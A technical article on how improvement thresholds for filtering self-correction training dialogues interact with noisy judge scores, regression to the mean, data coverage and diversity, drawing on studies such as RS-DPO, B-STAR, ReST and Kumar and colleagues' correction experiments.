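Multiple-choice questions also make it easier to correct an answer by luck if the request to revise states that the first answer was wrong. With four options, a random guess among the remaining three is right a third of the time instead of a quarter, and with two options, switching is always right. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested retries that told the model only that its previous answer was incorrect. The gains were small and inconsistent, and partly reflected incidental changes of answer, especially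 on multiple-choice and two-option questions.

A developer can estimate how much luck contributes to successful revisions by sampling fresh answers to the same problems. If eight of ten revisions of a wrong answer succeed and only three of ten fresh attempts do, the first answer probably helped. If both succeed three times in ten, the kept dialogue may contain no diagnosis of the error, which affects what a model can learn from it.

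### Scoring errors and regression to the mean

An exact answer checker leaves only the luck of the model's attempts. Judges and reward models add errors of their own, and a threshold selects dialogues in which those errors happened to increase Δ. Let q₁ and q₂ be the true quality of the first answer and the revision, and e₁ and e₂ the errors in their scores. With D for the true improvement, q₂ − q₁, the measured improvement is

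Δ = (q₂ + e₂) − (q₁ + e₁) = D + e₂ − e₁

*How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* uses the same decomposition for people's performance before and after brain stimulation. Because the first answer's score is subtracted, marking a first answer too low raises Δ just as much as marking a revision too high.

Suppose D follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each score has an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The variance of Δ is then 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. For normal variables, the expected value of D given Δ is

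E[D | Δ] = (Cov(D, Δ) / Var(Δ))·Δ = Δ/3

The same result follows from symmetry. Δ is the sum of D, e₂ and −e₁, which are independent and have the same distribution, so each accounts for a third of the total on average. If a dialogue appears to gain 3 points, then on average it has truly gained 1, and the scorer has marked its first answer 1 point too low and its revision 1 point too high.

To find the average for all dialogues that pass, write φ for the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ for its cumulative probability. The share kept is 1 − Φ(τ/√3), and the average measured gain is

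E[Δ | Δ ≥ τ] = √3·φ(τ/√3) / (1 − Φ(τ/√3))

Dividing this by three gives the average true gain.

| τ | Dialogues kept | Measured gain | True gain | First answer scored too low by | Revision scored too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 2.08 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 12% | 2.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 4% | 3.70 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Raising the threshold selects larger true improvements on average, but they grow only a third as fast as the measured ones. Among dialogues with the same Δ, the true improvement has a standard deviation of √(2/3) ≈ 0.82, so a dialogue with a measured gain of exactly 1 has a 34% chance of having become worse. At a measured gain of 3, the chance is still 11%.

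Statisticians call this regression to the mean, because extreme measurements tend to be closer to the average when repeated. *Regression to the mean* (2005), an epidemiology review, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurement error is larger and when researchers follow up only a group selected on its first measurement. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains that errors average zero across everyone but don't cancel within such a group, because a cutoff admits disproportionately many cases with large errors in their favor.

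Shanks demonstrated this with 200 simulated people and two measures that correlated at 0.28. The quarter who scored highest on one measure averaged 1.22 standard deviations above the mean on that measure, but only about 0.33 on the other. In general, the expected standardised score on the second measure is r times the standardised score on the first, where r is the correlation between them. In the dialogue example, two independent scorings of the same dialogues would give values of Δ that correlate at 1/3, so a second scoring would show, on average, a third of the gain that got a dialogue through the filter.

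The example is generous in assuming that revision has no effect on average. Without special training, models can do worse on their second attempt, as Kumar and colleagues found. If the average true improvement is μ and the standard deviations stay the same, then

E[D | Δ] = μ + (Δ − μ)/3

With μ = −1, a dialogue with a measured gain of 2 has an expected true gain of zero, and if the measured gain is below 2, the true change is more likely to be a loss than a gain. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a similar calculation for systems that keep a proposed change when it appears to help. If a change makes the system worse by e and the measurement error has standard deviation e, the error averages about 1.53e when the change is accepted, so the change appears to help by about 0.53e on average.

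The distribution of the judge's errors also affects which dialogues pass. Heavy-tailed errors are extreme far more often than normally distributed ones. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are heavy-tailed, with much heavier tails than true quality has, the expected true quality of what passes falls back to the average for unselected cases as the threshold rises without limit. A scale of 1 to 10 limits the size of any error, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but occasional gross errors have a similar effect. Suppose 10 of 1,000 dialogues truly gain at least 6 points, and in another 20 the judge wrongly gives a 1 to a first answer worth 9. If the revisions in those 20 also score 9, each dialogue appears to gain 8 points. At τ = 6 the filter keeps 30 dialogues, two thirds of which pass only because of the judge's error. Raising τ to 8 still keeps those 20, so any dialogues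 this removes from the 30 are real corrections.

### How noisy real scores are

Yagubyan's judges scored each answer 50 times, and repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points. Δ is the difference between two such noisy scores, so for two equally good answers it would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.60 ≈ 0.85. If the errors are roughly normal, about 12% of dialogues with no true improvement would pass τ = 1, but only about 1% would pass τ = 2. Most of the answers scored close to the maximum, which left little room for upward errors, so the noise could be larger for weaker answers.

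The effect of 0.60 points of noise depends on how much revisions really change. In general the true share of a measured gain is

σ_D² / (σ_D² + σ₁² + σ₂²)

where σ_D is the standard deviation of true improvement, and σ₁ and σ₂ are those of the two scoring errors. With Yagubyan's noise, this is 58% if true improvements have a standard deviation of 1 point, and 26% if it is half a point. The latter is the likelier situation when a model mostly rewords its first answer.

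Psychologists call this share the reliability of a difference score, and it can be low even when both of the original scores are good. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the usual formula for two scores that vary equally:

ρ_D = (ρ₁₁ + ρ₂₂ − 2ρ₁₂) / (2 − 2ρ₁₂)

Here ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, meaning the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and ρ₁₂ is the correlation between them. If both reliabilities are 0.8 and the scores correlate at 0.7, ρ_D is 0.2/0.6, or one third, as in the table above. If the scores correlate at only 0.3, ρ_D rises to 0.71. So a judge can be quite good at ranking answers across a dataset and still be poor at measuring the change between two similar answers to one problem.

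A published reliability figure can't be assumed to hold for a new set of dialogues. In a simulation in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), a judge's error rate stayed at 4.72%, but a standard reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. Yagubyan found that noise made up 44.7% of the variance in scores, but that share depends on both the answers and the judges. Developers therefore need to measure the noise on their own dialogues.

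### Scoring answers more than once

Scoring the same answers twice is enough for a first estimate. Two independent scores of one answer differ only because of scoring error, so the standard deviation of their difference, divided by √2, estimates the noise in a single score. Subtracting the noise variance of both scores from the variance of Δ estimates σ_D², the variance of true improvement. In the worked example, Δ has variance 3 and each score has noise variance 1, so true improvement has variance 1.

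The repeated scores must be able to differ. At temperature 0, a judge gives nearly the same output every time, which hides its sensitivity to small changes. Zhu points out that repeating a single prompt measures only the randomness of the judge's sampling, and recommends varying the wording of the instructions. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions for choosing between two answers, the majority choice changed in 5 of 20 cases. Scoring more times does not remove errors that a judge makes under every wording, such as favoring longer answers.

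Averaging several scores before applying the threshold improves the selection. In the worked example, averaging k independent scores per answer reduces the noise variance to 1/k, and the true share of a measured gain becomes k/(k + 2), which is one third for a single score, a half for two and two thirds for four. Less noise also means that fewer dialogues pass a fixed threshold, so a fair comparison has to keep the acceptance rate constant. If the developer keeps the top 12% of dialogues, the average true gain is 0.95 with one score, 1.17 with two and 1.35 with four, compared with 1.65 if the scores were perfect.

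Averaging doesn't remove the bias from the reported gain, however, because the scores that select the dialogues also measure their improvement. Selecting on one scoring and measuring the gain on another removes it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) applies this to rankings of language models, choosing the leading model on half of a benchmark's tasks and estimating its performance on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the leader's scores on the two halves differed by 2.38 percentage points on average before any correction. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which reviews such methods for experiments, notes that splitting the data removes the bias but leaves less data for choosing the winner. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results recovers some of the loss.

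The developer can score every answer once, apply the threshold, and then score the kept dialogues again. Both the first answer and the revision need new scores. In the worked example at τ = 2, the original scores give an average gain of 2.86 points. Rescoring only the revisions reduces it to 1.91, because the first answers still have scores that are too low. Rescoring both gives the true average gain of 0.95.

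This check adds little scoring because it needs only a random sample of the dialogues that pass the filter. Filtering 10,000 dialogues takes 20,000 scores, and at τ = 2 about 1,240 dialogues pass. Rescoring both answers in 200 of them adds 400 scores, or 2%, and estimates the average true gain to within about 0.23 points.

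## How strict can the threshold be before the data becomes too small or too uniform?

Researchers have not found a fixed limit. In the clearest experiment, a strict filter kept a fifth as much data as a loose one but produced a model of similar quality, and the best threshold depended on the benchmark and the scorer. A strict threshold can do harm by leaving fewer dialogues, covering fewer distinct problems, and reducing the variety of answers to each problem. A developer can measure each of these losses separately, and can limit the loss of problems and answer variety while still filtering.

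### Measuring the three losses

A developer can use the acceptance rate to measure the loss of examples, and coverage, the share of training problems with at least one kept dialogue, to measure the loss of problems. To measure variety, they can remove near-copies and then count the different answers kept for each covered problem.

Suppose a model produces 20 independent dialogues for each of 1,000 problems, and revising has no effect on average. Suppose also that its scores are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 2 points on half the problems and 1 point on the other half. The filter then leaves the following.

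| τ | Dialogues kept | Acceptance rate | Problems covered | Dialogues per covered problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,016 | 30% | 998 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 3,184 | 16% | 901 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 810 | 4% | 426 | 1.9 |

Raising the threshold τ from 1 to 2 removes almost half the dialogues but only a tenth of the problems, because most problems had more than one dialogue. Raising it from 2 to 4 removes more than half of the remaining problems, mostly those with less variable scores.

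Generating more dialogues restores the number kept under a stricter threshold, but not the number of problems they cover. With 79 dialogues generated per problem, a threshold of 4 keeps about 3,200 dialogues, as many as a threshold of 2 keeps with 20 per problem. These cover only 584 problems, compared with 901 at the lower threshold.

Filters for single answers have caused similar losses on real data. *DART-Math* (2024) examined a public dataset made by sampling solutions to MATH problems and keeping the correct ones. The hardest level had the most problems in the original collection, but filtering removed over half of them, and that level supplied only 10.5% of the solutions that remained. Such problems may still be solvable, since the models in the study, given enough attempts, found a correct answer to more than 99% of the problems in MATH500.

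The number of examples can also overstate their variety. In *Delta-Based Neural Architecture Search* (2026), language models wrote code for neural networks, and a second filter removed near-duplicates from the programs that had passed a score threshold. It kept only 88 of 627 programs (14.0%) from a DeepSeek model and slightly smaller shares from two other models. The study attributes these low rates to a deliberately conservative test and a limited supply of distinct designs, so they don't show how repetitive self-correction dialogues are, but they are a reason for developers to count distinct answers as well as accepted ones.

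### A threshold sweep on preference pairs

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained models at several levels of strictness and reported how much data each level left. Its filter compares independent answers to the same prompt, not a first answer with its revision. It also uses a different kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about self-correction dialogues.

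A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and a reward model scored them. The filter kept a pair of answers if

σ((r₁ − r₂)/T) > η

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, η is the threshold, and T sets how quickly a gap in scores counts as a clear preference. Solving for the gap gives

r₁ − r₂ > T·ln(η/(1 − η))

At T = 1, thresholds of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 require reward gaps of about 1.39, 1.73 and 2.20 between the two answers. If the reward model is accurate, the 0.85 threshold keeps only pairs in which a person would prefer the better answer more than 85% of the time.

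Khaki and colleagues used prompts from two collections, Anthropic's helpfulness conversations and WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers. They also compared two reward models of the same size, a narrow one that they had trained only on WebGPT preferences and a broad one trained on several collections. GPT-4 graded the resulting models on two benchmarks. MT-Bench scores 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval gives the percentage of answers, here to 300 questions, that beat those of an older OpenAI model.

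| Prompts, reward model | η | Pairs kept | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, broad | 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.67 (2.33) |
| Anthropic, broad | 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.17 (2.53) |
| Anthropic, broad | 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.75 (2.54) |
| WebGPT, narrow | 0.80 | 29,698 | 5.31 | 72.91 (2.57) |
| WebGPT, narrow | 0.85 | 11,458 | 5.24 | 72.33 (2.59) |
| WebGPT, narrow | 0.90 | 3,449 | 5.13 | 68.90 (2.68) |
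| WebGPT, broad | 0.80 | 70,510 | 5.20 | 67.56 (2.71) |
| WebGPT, broad | 0.85 | 33,755 | 5.35 | 74.92 (2.51) |
| WebGPT, broad | 0.90 | 12,611 | 5.35 | 71.91 (2.60) |

Every setting improved on the model's scores before preference training, which were 5.12 on MT-Bench and 60.20% on AlpacaEval. The best threshold varied with the benchmark and the reward model. On the Anthropic prompts, the middle threshold did best on MT-Bench and the loosest on AlpacaEval. On WebGPT, the loosest threshold did best with the narrow reward model and worst with the broad one. Khaki and colleagues suggest that a very loose filter admits pairs of responses that are similar in quality, and so much data that training fails to converge.

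Many of these differences could be due to chance. The largest difference on AlpacaEval, between 74.92% and 67.56%, is about twice its standard error if the two measurements are independent. The 5.9-point difference on the Anthropic prompts is about 1.7 times its standard error.

A second sweep, which varied T instead of η, also shows noise in the scores. At T = 0.8 and η = 0.85, the required gap is again 1.39, and the filter kept 63,796 pairs, almost exactly as many as in the first row of the table. The resulting model scored 5.31 on MT-Bench and 77.33% on AlpacaEval, compared with 5.36 and 79.67% for the model in that row. Nearly identical filters thus produced models 2.3 points apart on AlpacaEval, so a developer shouldn't choose a threshold based on a difference that small.

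The sweep also shows that a threshold doesn't transfer from one scorer to another. On WebGPT, η = 0.85 kept almost three times as many pairs with the broad reward model, whose scores were more spread out. Fixing the acceptance rate instead would make the datasets equal in size, but they could still contain different pairs. *Less is More* (2025) found only a weak correlation between score gaps from an external reward model and gaps calculated from a language model's own answer probabilities. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that these two measures often conflict on the same data.

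A dataset can't cover more prompts than it has pairs. The strictest WebGPT dataset has 3,449 pairs for 12,193 prompts, so at least 72% of the prompts have no pairs in it. It could cover even fewer prompts, because one prompt can supply many pairs. If one of a prompt's 16 answers is very bad and the rest are good, the filter can keep 15 pairs that all share the same rejected answer. The same problem occurs in dialogues when a developer samples several revisions of each first answer, because one poor first answer can supply several examples.

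### Comparing thresholds at equal size

A sweep like this changes the amount of data, the kind of data and the amount of training together. Khaki and colleagues made four passes through each dataset in batches of 64, or about 4,000 updates for the loosest Anthropic setting and 800 for the strictest.

Their size-matched control allows a fair comparison with methods that use one pair per prompt. They reduced the two η = 0.90 datasets from the broad reward model to one pair per prompt on average, leaving 10,300 pairs for Anthropic and 12,193 for WebGPT. The resulting models scored 5.37 and 5.35 on MT-Bench. One of the other methods, pairing the best answer with the worst, scored 5.34 on the Anthropic prompts. To compare thresholds, they would also have had to cut the looser datasets to the same size.

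*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of selection from the effect of dataset size. The study filtered preference pairs to train reward models for particular countries. For each country, it also trained on three random subsets, each the same size as the filtered set, and averaged the results. The filtered data, combined with the study's weighting scheme, gave higher accuracy than the random subsets. A developer can make the same comparison with self-correction dialogues, but a random sample of unfiltered dialogues would include some that change a right answer to a wrong one. Sampling from dialogues that pass a looser threshold would isolate the effect of the added strictness.

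*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the score gap between the two answers in each preference pair while holding the amount of data steady. A judge scored answers from 0 to 9, and the study compared small gaps of 1 point, moderate gaps of 2 or 3, and large gaps of 4 or more. Averaged over six benchmarks, moderate gaps beat small ones by 1.29 points and large ones by 5.42. A stricter threshold can therefore hurt performance even when it doesn't shrink the dataset.

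In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 answers per prompt and selected one pair from each prompt, so the prompts covered stayed the same. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best training pairs combined an answer scoring about two standard deviations above the prompt's mean with one scoring about two below. The resulting model won 48.18% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, after an adjustment for answer length. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave a win rate about 3 points lower. When both answers came from above the mean, with a gap of only one standard deviation, the win rate fell to 34.63%.

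Both studies found that very small and very large gaps did worse than medium ones, but part of the reason may be specific to DPO. DPO trains the model to tell two answers apart, which is too easy when the rejected answer is terrible. Xiao and colleagues found that the pairs with the widest gaps gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which they take as a possible sign of overfitting. Fine-tuning on revisions doesn't involve this comparison, so the same middle range may not be best for dialogues.

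Another result from He and colleagues probably matters more for dialogues. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose better answer scored at least 8 outperformed pairs whose better answer scored 6 or less by 9.35 points, a larger effect than that of the gap. This is a reason to combine a moderate improvement threshold with a minimum score for the revision, rather than use a very high improvement threshold alone.

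Evidence from other filters also points to a middle setting, though with less control over dataset size. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) had a model generate training data from images and kept the most self-consistent part. Keeping the top 20% worked better than 5%, 50% or 80%. In *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026), a higher threshold selected more instructions for rewriting before preference training. Stricter settings generally helped, but the SimPO training method did worse at the high end, probably because the answers had become less diverse, according to the study.

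### Diversity over repeated rounds

When a developer repeats the process, the filter also shapes the model that writes the next dataset. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tracked this in *B-STAR* for single answers, which they filtered with an absolute threshold. They trained Mistral-7B on its own solutions to MATH problems for nine rounds and measured diversity as the share of different equations among the correct solutions.

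Zeng and colleagues found that diversity fell sharply over the rounds when their filter checked only the final answer. Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, maintained diversity. They suggest that checking only answers favours one familiar line of reasoning, while scoring steps allows a wider range of good solutions through.

Their main results show how this can affect coverage. Before training on its own answers, the model solved 17.0% of the test problems in a single attempt and 60.8% in at least one of 32 attempts. Training with the answer-only filter raised the single-attempt rate to 23.0% but lowered the share solved at least once in 32 attempts to 57.2%. The share of problems with at least four different correct solutions among the 32 rose from 31.2% to 38.2%. The model became more reliable on many problems but stopped solving some that it had occasionally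 solved before. With the process reward model added, it solved 23.2% in a single attempt and 62.6% in at least one of 32.

A fixed threshold can also stop working if the scores become too similar. *No Model Required* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a Llama model on its own documents and tested filters based on how predictable the text was. One filter scored each document using the probabilities a language model assigned to it. After one round of training on 40 documents, the standard deviation of these scores fell from 2.17 to about 0.13, which left little basis for ranking the documents. A filter that measured predictability from the text alone preserved more of the vocabulary and variety in phrasing over six rounds. These measures describe variety within a document, not between several answers to one problem. But if the scores in a set of dialogues narrowed in the same way, improvements would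 shrink too, and fewer dialogues would pass the same τ each round. A filter can even pass nothing, as happened when Moskvoretskii and colleagues sampled one revision per question.

### The balance score

Zeng and colleagues also proposed a way to choose the threshold from the data. Suppose the filter keeps n answers to a problem, and n′ of them are correct and different from one another. The balance score is

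min(n′/n*, 1) · n′/n

The first factor increases with the number of correct answers, up to a target of n*, and the second is higher when there are fewer bad or duplicate answers. The target is the number of training examples wanted per round divided by the number of problems, rounded up. Zeng and colleagues wanted 67,500 examples from 11,500 problems, or 5.9 per problem, so n* was 6.

Consider three filters applied to the same problem:

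- A loose filter keeps 12 answers, 6 of them correct and different. It scores 1 × 6/12 = 0.50.
- A moderate filter keeps 6, of which 5 are correct and different. It scores 5/6 × 5/6 ≈ 0.69.
- A strict filter keeps 2, both correct and different. It scores 2/6 × 1 ≈ 0.33.

The strict filter makes no mistakes but scores lowest because it keeps too little data. The cap at n* prevents easy problems with dozens of correct answers from offsetting hard problems with none. To adapt the score to self-correction, a developer could count distinct dialogues with genuine corrections. This would require a reliable way to recognise such corrections, at least on a sample.

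Before each round, Zeng and colleagues tried combinations of threshold and sampling temperature on 600 problems and chose the pair with the highest average balance score. The threshold was 0 in the first round and −0.1 in the other eight. The temperature rose from 0.5 to between 0.8 and 1.1, which made the later answers more varied. The average balance score rose from 0.470 to 0.679.

The lowering of the threshold to −0.1 is hard to explain from the published formula. An answer gets 1 point if correct and 0 if wrong, plus a process score between −1 and 1. Every correct answer therefore scores at least 0, so lowering the threshold to −0.1 would admit almost only wrong answers, which can't raise the balance score. The program may have combined the scores differently. Zeng and colleagues interpret the change as evidence that a stronger model needs less rigorous filtering, but the formula doesn't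 support this.

They then tested what each adjustment contributed to the percentage of problems solved.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold and temperature | 23.2 | 46.8 |
| Adjusting the threshold only | 24.6 | 49.1 |
| Adjusting the temperature only | 25.0 | 53.1 |
| Adjusting both | 27.8 | 53.8 |

Adjusting the threshold alone raised the MATH score by 1.4 points, or seven of the test's 500 problems, which could easily be chance. Adjusting both the threshold and the temperature gained 23 problems. On GSM8K, most of the gain came from adjusting the temperature. Changing how the model generates answers may therefore help more than changing how strictly the filter selects them.

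The schedule's final settings, a temperature of 1.1 and a threshold of −0.1, worked poorly when Zeng and colleagues used them from the beginning. Accuracy was only 18.2% on MATH and 40.4% on GSM8K, well below the results for the fixed settings in the table. Their best fixed combination also did worse than the changing schedule.

### Raising the threshold in steps

In *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023) raised the threshold as training progressed. Their model generated a large batch of translations, and a reward model scored them from 0 to 1. They then fine-tuned the model several times on the same batch, with rising thresholds taken from the sequence 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, so each step used fewer but higher-scoring translations.

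The two schedules are compatible because ReST tightens the filter over several passes through one batch, while Zeng and colleagues adjusted it for a new batch each round. In ReST, the model learns from a broad selection before a narrow one. To guard against overfitting to the small final subsets, Gulcehre and colleagues continued each step from the previous model at a lower learning rate and kept the original human translations in the mixture.

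Average reward rose with each step on all three translation tasks. On German to English, it was 71.9 out of 100 after training on the whole first batch and 77.8 after four more steps with rising thresholds. A second batch with three such steps raised it to 83.1.

Human raters scored translations from 0 to 6, and rated every version of ReST significantly higher than ordinary supervised training. But they ranked the versions differently from the reward model. Reward kept rising with a second batch, while human scores were higher with only one. Gulcehre and colleagues attribute this to the reward model becoming less accurate as the translations became less like those it was trained on. The human evaluation therefore supports the method as a whole, but doesn't confirm that each increase in the threshold produced better translations.

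### Accepting examples by chance

Liu and colleagues' statistical rejection sampling offers a softer alternative to a fixed cutoff. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ada-RS*, adapted it to preference pairs for a shopping assistant that calls software tools. The reward favoured correct calls and penalised unnecessary reasoning. For each request, the model wrote six answers, which form 15 pairs, and the filter accepted a pair with probability

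exp((Δ − Δ_max)/β)

Δ is the difference in reward between the two answers, and Δ_max is the largest difference for that request. A smaller β makes the filter stricter. A pair whose difference is 0.2 below the largest has an 82% chance of being accepted at β = 1, a 14% chance at β = 0.1 and almost no chance at β = 0.01.

| β | Pairs accepted | Correct tool calls | Requests on which the model reasoned first |
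|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 84.10% | 50.60% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 86.26% | 50.48% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 89.24% | 6.10% |
| 0.01 | 23% | 89.68% | 16.97% |
| about 0 | 10% | 90.04% | 13.03% |

Accuracy was highest at the strictest setting, which used about 12,000 pairs instead of 96,000. Most of the gain had already appeared at β = 0.1, where the model also reasoned least often. Ge and colleagues didn't measure the diversity of the accepted pairs, and they tested only one model in one simulated shop.

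The formula helps explain why so little data was enough. The pair with the largest difference for each request has an acceptance probability of 1, so every request keeps at least one pair even at the strictest setting. The filter can therefore discard 90% of the pairs without dropping any requests, whereas an improvement threshold can reject every dialogue for a problem. However, the relative rule accepts the best pair for a request even when the difference is tiny. A developer who applied it to dialogues could also require a small minimum improvement, though this would drop some problems.

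### Limits for each problem

A quota protects variety more directly by limiting how many examples one problem can supply. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines quotas with a minimum gap. For each instruction, it keeps the four passing pairs with the largest gaps. It also allows each answer to appear at most twice in the whole dataset, which prevents one very bad answer from dominating. Xiong and colleagues' limit of one dialogue per first answer has a similar effect.

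In the example with 1,000 problems, a developer could set τ = 1 and apply a quota of one dialogue per problem, keeping the one with the largest gain. This leaves 998 dialogues, each from a different problem, whereas τ = 4 without a quota keeps 810 dialogues from only 426 problems. The average gain is smaller with the quota, about 4.0 points compared with 5.3, because it includes problems on which scores vary less. Choosing the largest of 20 measured gains also favours dialogues whose gains were overestimated, so a noisy judge would need to score the leading candidates again.

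Quotas can't help with problems that have no successful dialogues, but the developer can generate more dialogues for them. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) samples difficult problems for additional rounds, then combines the correct solutions with multi-turn dialogues, using markers to distinguish the two sources. If one dialogue in 100 passes the filter, 20 attempts have an 18% chance of producing at least one usable example, and 200 attempts have an 87% chance. Limiting the extra attempts to problems that still have no examples takes much less compute than sampling every problem 200 times.

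## What does a model learn from dialogues in which the second answer is always better?

Dialogues in which the second answer is always better give a model many examples of replacing a poor answer and none of leaving a good one alone. In some experiments, models trained only on such dialogues changed so many right answers to wrong ones that revising lowered their accuracy. In others, models trained this way did slightly better than models whose training data also included unchanged right answers. The result seems to depend on the kind of question, how the model revised before training, and which model wrote the first answers.

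### Learning that the first answer is wrong

With a right-or-wrong score, every dialogue that passes an improvement filter begins with a wrong answer. A model can fit such data by ruling out whatever it answered first. Suppose the model gives each possible answer k a probability pₖ of being right, and its first answer was j. The probabilities that best fit the filtered revisions are then

P(revision = k | first answer = j) = pₖ / (1 − pⱼ) for k ≠ j

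and zero for k = j. On a yes-or-no question this gives the opposite answer a probability of 1, even if the model was 95% sure of its first answer. A model that followed this rule would repair every wrong answer and spoil every right one.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues came very close to this outcome in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024). They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write the right answer when given a question and a first answer. The first answers in the training data were all wrong, all right, or a mixture. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. The last two columns give shares of the right and the wrong first answers, not of all problems.

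| Task | First answers in training | First answer right | Revision right | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | wrong only | 58.8% | 41.5% | 1.3% | 98.9% |
| BoolQ | right only | 53.8% | 53.8% | 99.1% | 1.0% |
| BoolQ | both | 62.4% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 57.8% |
| MMLU | wrong only | 47.6% | 27.4% | 5.1% | 47.6% |
| MMLU | right only | 26.4% | 26.4% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
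| MMLU | both | 51.2% | 55.5% | 85.5% | 24.0% |
| GSM8K | wrong only | 33.1% | 42.2% | 80.5% | 23.2% |
| GSM8K | right only | 30.3% | 34.2% | 94.6% | 8.0% |
| GSM8K | both | 36.0% | 44.2% | 89.9% | 18.4% |

On BoolQ, the model trained on wrong first answers switched its answer almost every time. It scored 41.5% after revising, close to the 41.2% it would have scored by always giving the opposite answer. It corrected 98.9% of wrong first answers, so it would appear to revise well in a test that contained only those.

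On GSM8K, by contrast, a model trained only on dialogues with wrong first answers improved its accuracy by 9.1 points from the first answer to the second. It also kept 80.5% of its right answers, slightly more than the 75.2% kept by a model trained on ordinary question-and-answer pairs. The result probably differs because GSM8K answers are longer. A revision is a worked solution in which the final number takes up only a few tokens, so most of the loss comes from the steps, and the model mainly learns to solve the problem. When the answer is a single choice, the model can reduce the loss much more easily by ruling out the first answer.

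Yang and colleagues also varied the share of right first answers in the BoolQ training data while keeping the amount of data constant, and averaged three training runs for each share. As the share rose, the model kept more of its right answers and corrected fewer of its wrong ones. Accuracy after revision was highest when about 40% of the first answers were right. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, any improvement threshold above zero removes every dialogue with a right first answer.

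A developer with graded scores can restore such examples by adding a second rule that also keeps a dialogue if the first answer reaches a high minimum score and the revision scores no lower. Among the six dialogues scored from 1 to 10 in the first section, a minimum of 8 would restore the 9 → 9 dialogue.

### Fine-tuning on a model's own corrections

Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison with dialogues that a model generated itself. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote many two-turn dialogues on MATH problems, and they trained it on those that went from wrong to right, either alone or together with dialogues in which both answers were right. They did the same with pairs assembled from separate attempts. They ran three rounds of generating, filtering and training for the real dialogues and one for the assembled pairs. They tested on 500 other MATH problems.

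| Training data | First answer right | Revision right | Wrong-to-right rate | Right-to-wrong rate | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 70% |
| Real dialogues, wrong to right | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 65% |
| Real dialogues, right to right added | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 96% |
| Assembled pairs, wrong to right | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 93% |
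| Assembled pairs, right to right added | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Before training, the model's second answer corrected a wrong first answer on 23 of the 500 problems and replaced a right one with a wrong one on 79. After training on real wrong-to-right dialogues, these counts rose to 27 and 98, so the filtered data made the model's existing tendency to spoil right answers somewhat worse. Adding right-to-right dialogues reduced the number of spoiled answers to 11, but corrections also fell by about half, to 13, so revising gained only two problems overall.

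The missing right-to-right examples can't be the whole explanation, because the assembled wrong-to-right pairs lacked them too, yet the model trained on those pairs kept 93% of its right answers. After right-to-right pairs were added, that model no longer corrected wrong answers or spoiled right ones. Adding these pairs therefore helped with one kind of data but stopped correction with the other, and the effect probably depends on their proportion, as it did on BoolQ.

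Kumar and colleagues also measured how much the models changed their answers, dividing the number of edits between two answers by their combined length. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the models trained on corrections often made no edits at all. Such data makes copying easy to learn, because a revision that fixes one line usually repeats the rest. Small edits can still do harm. After the model was trained on real wrong-to-right dialogues, a quarter of its revisions changed whether the answer was right, mostly for the worse.

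### When the first answers change

Training also changes the model's first answers, so the mistakes it has to correct may no longer resemble those in its training data, a mismatch called distribution shift. Kumar and colleagues tested for this while training a model on assembled pairs. They had it revise both a fixed set of answers from the original model and its own current answers. It became better at correcting the original model's answers, including those to problems outside the training set, but worse at correcting its own.

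The same thing happened with code. Training on assembled pairs raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, written by another model, from 47.3% to 59.8%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to revise its own programs. Revision raised its accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7% before training, but lowered it from 56.1% to 54.3% afterward. These are changes of only five and three problems, but the 12.5-point gain in repairing another model's programs clearly did not carry over to revising its own.

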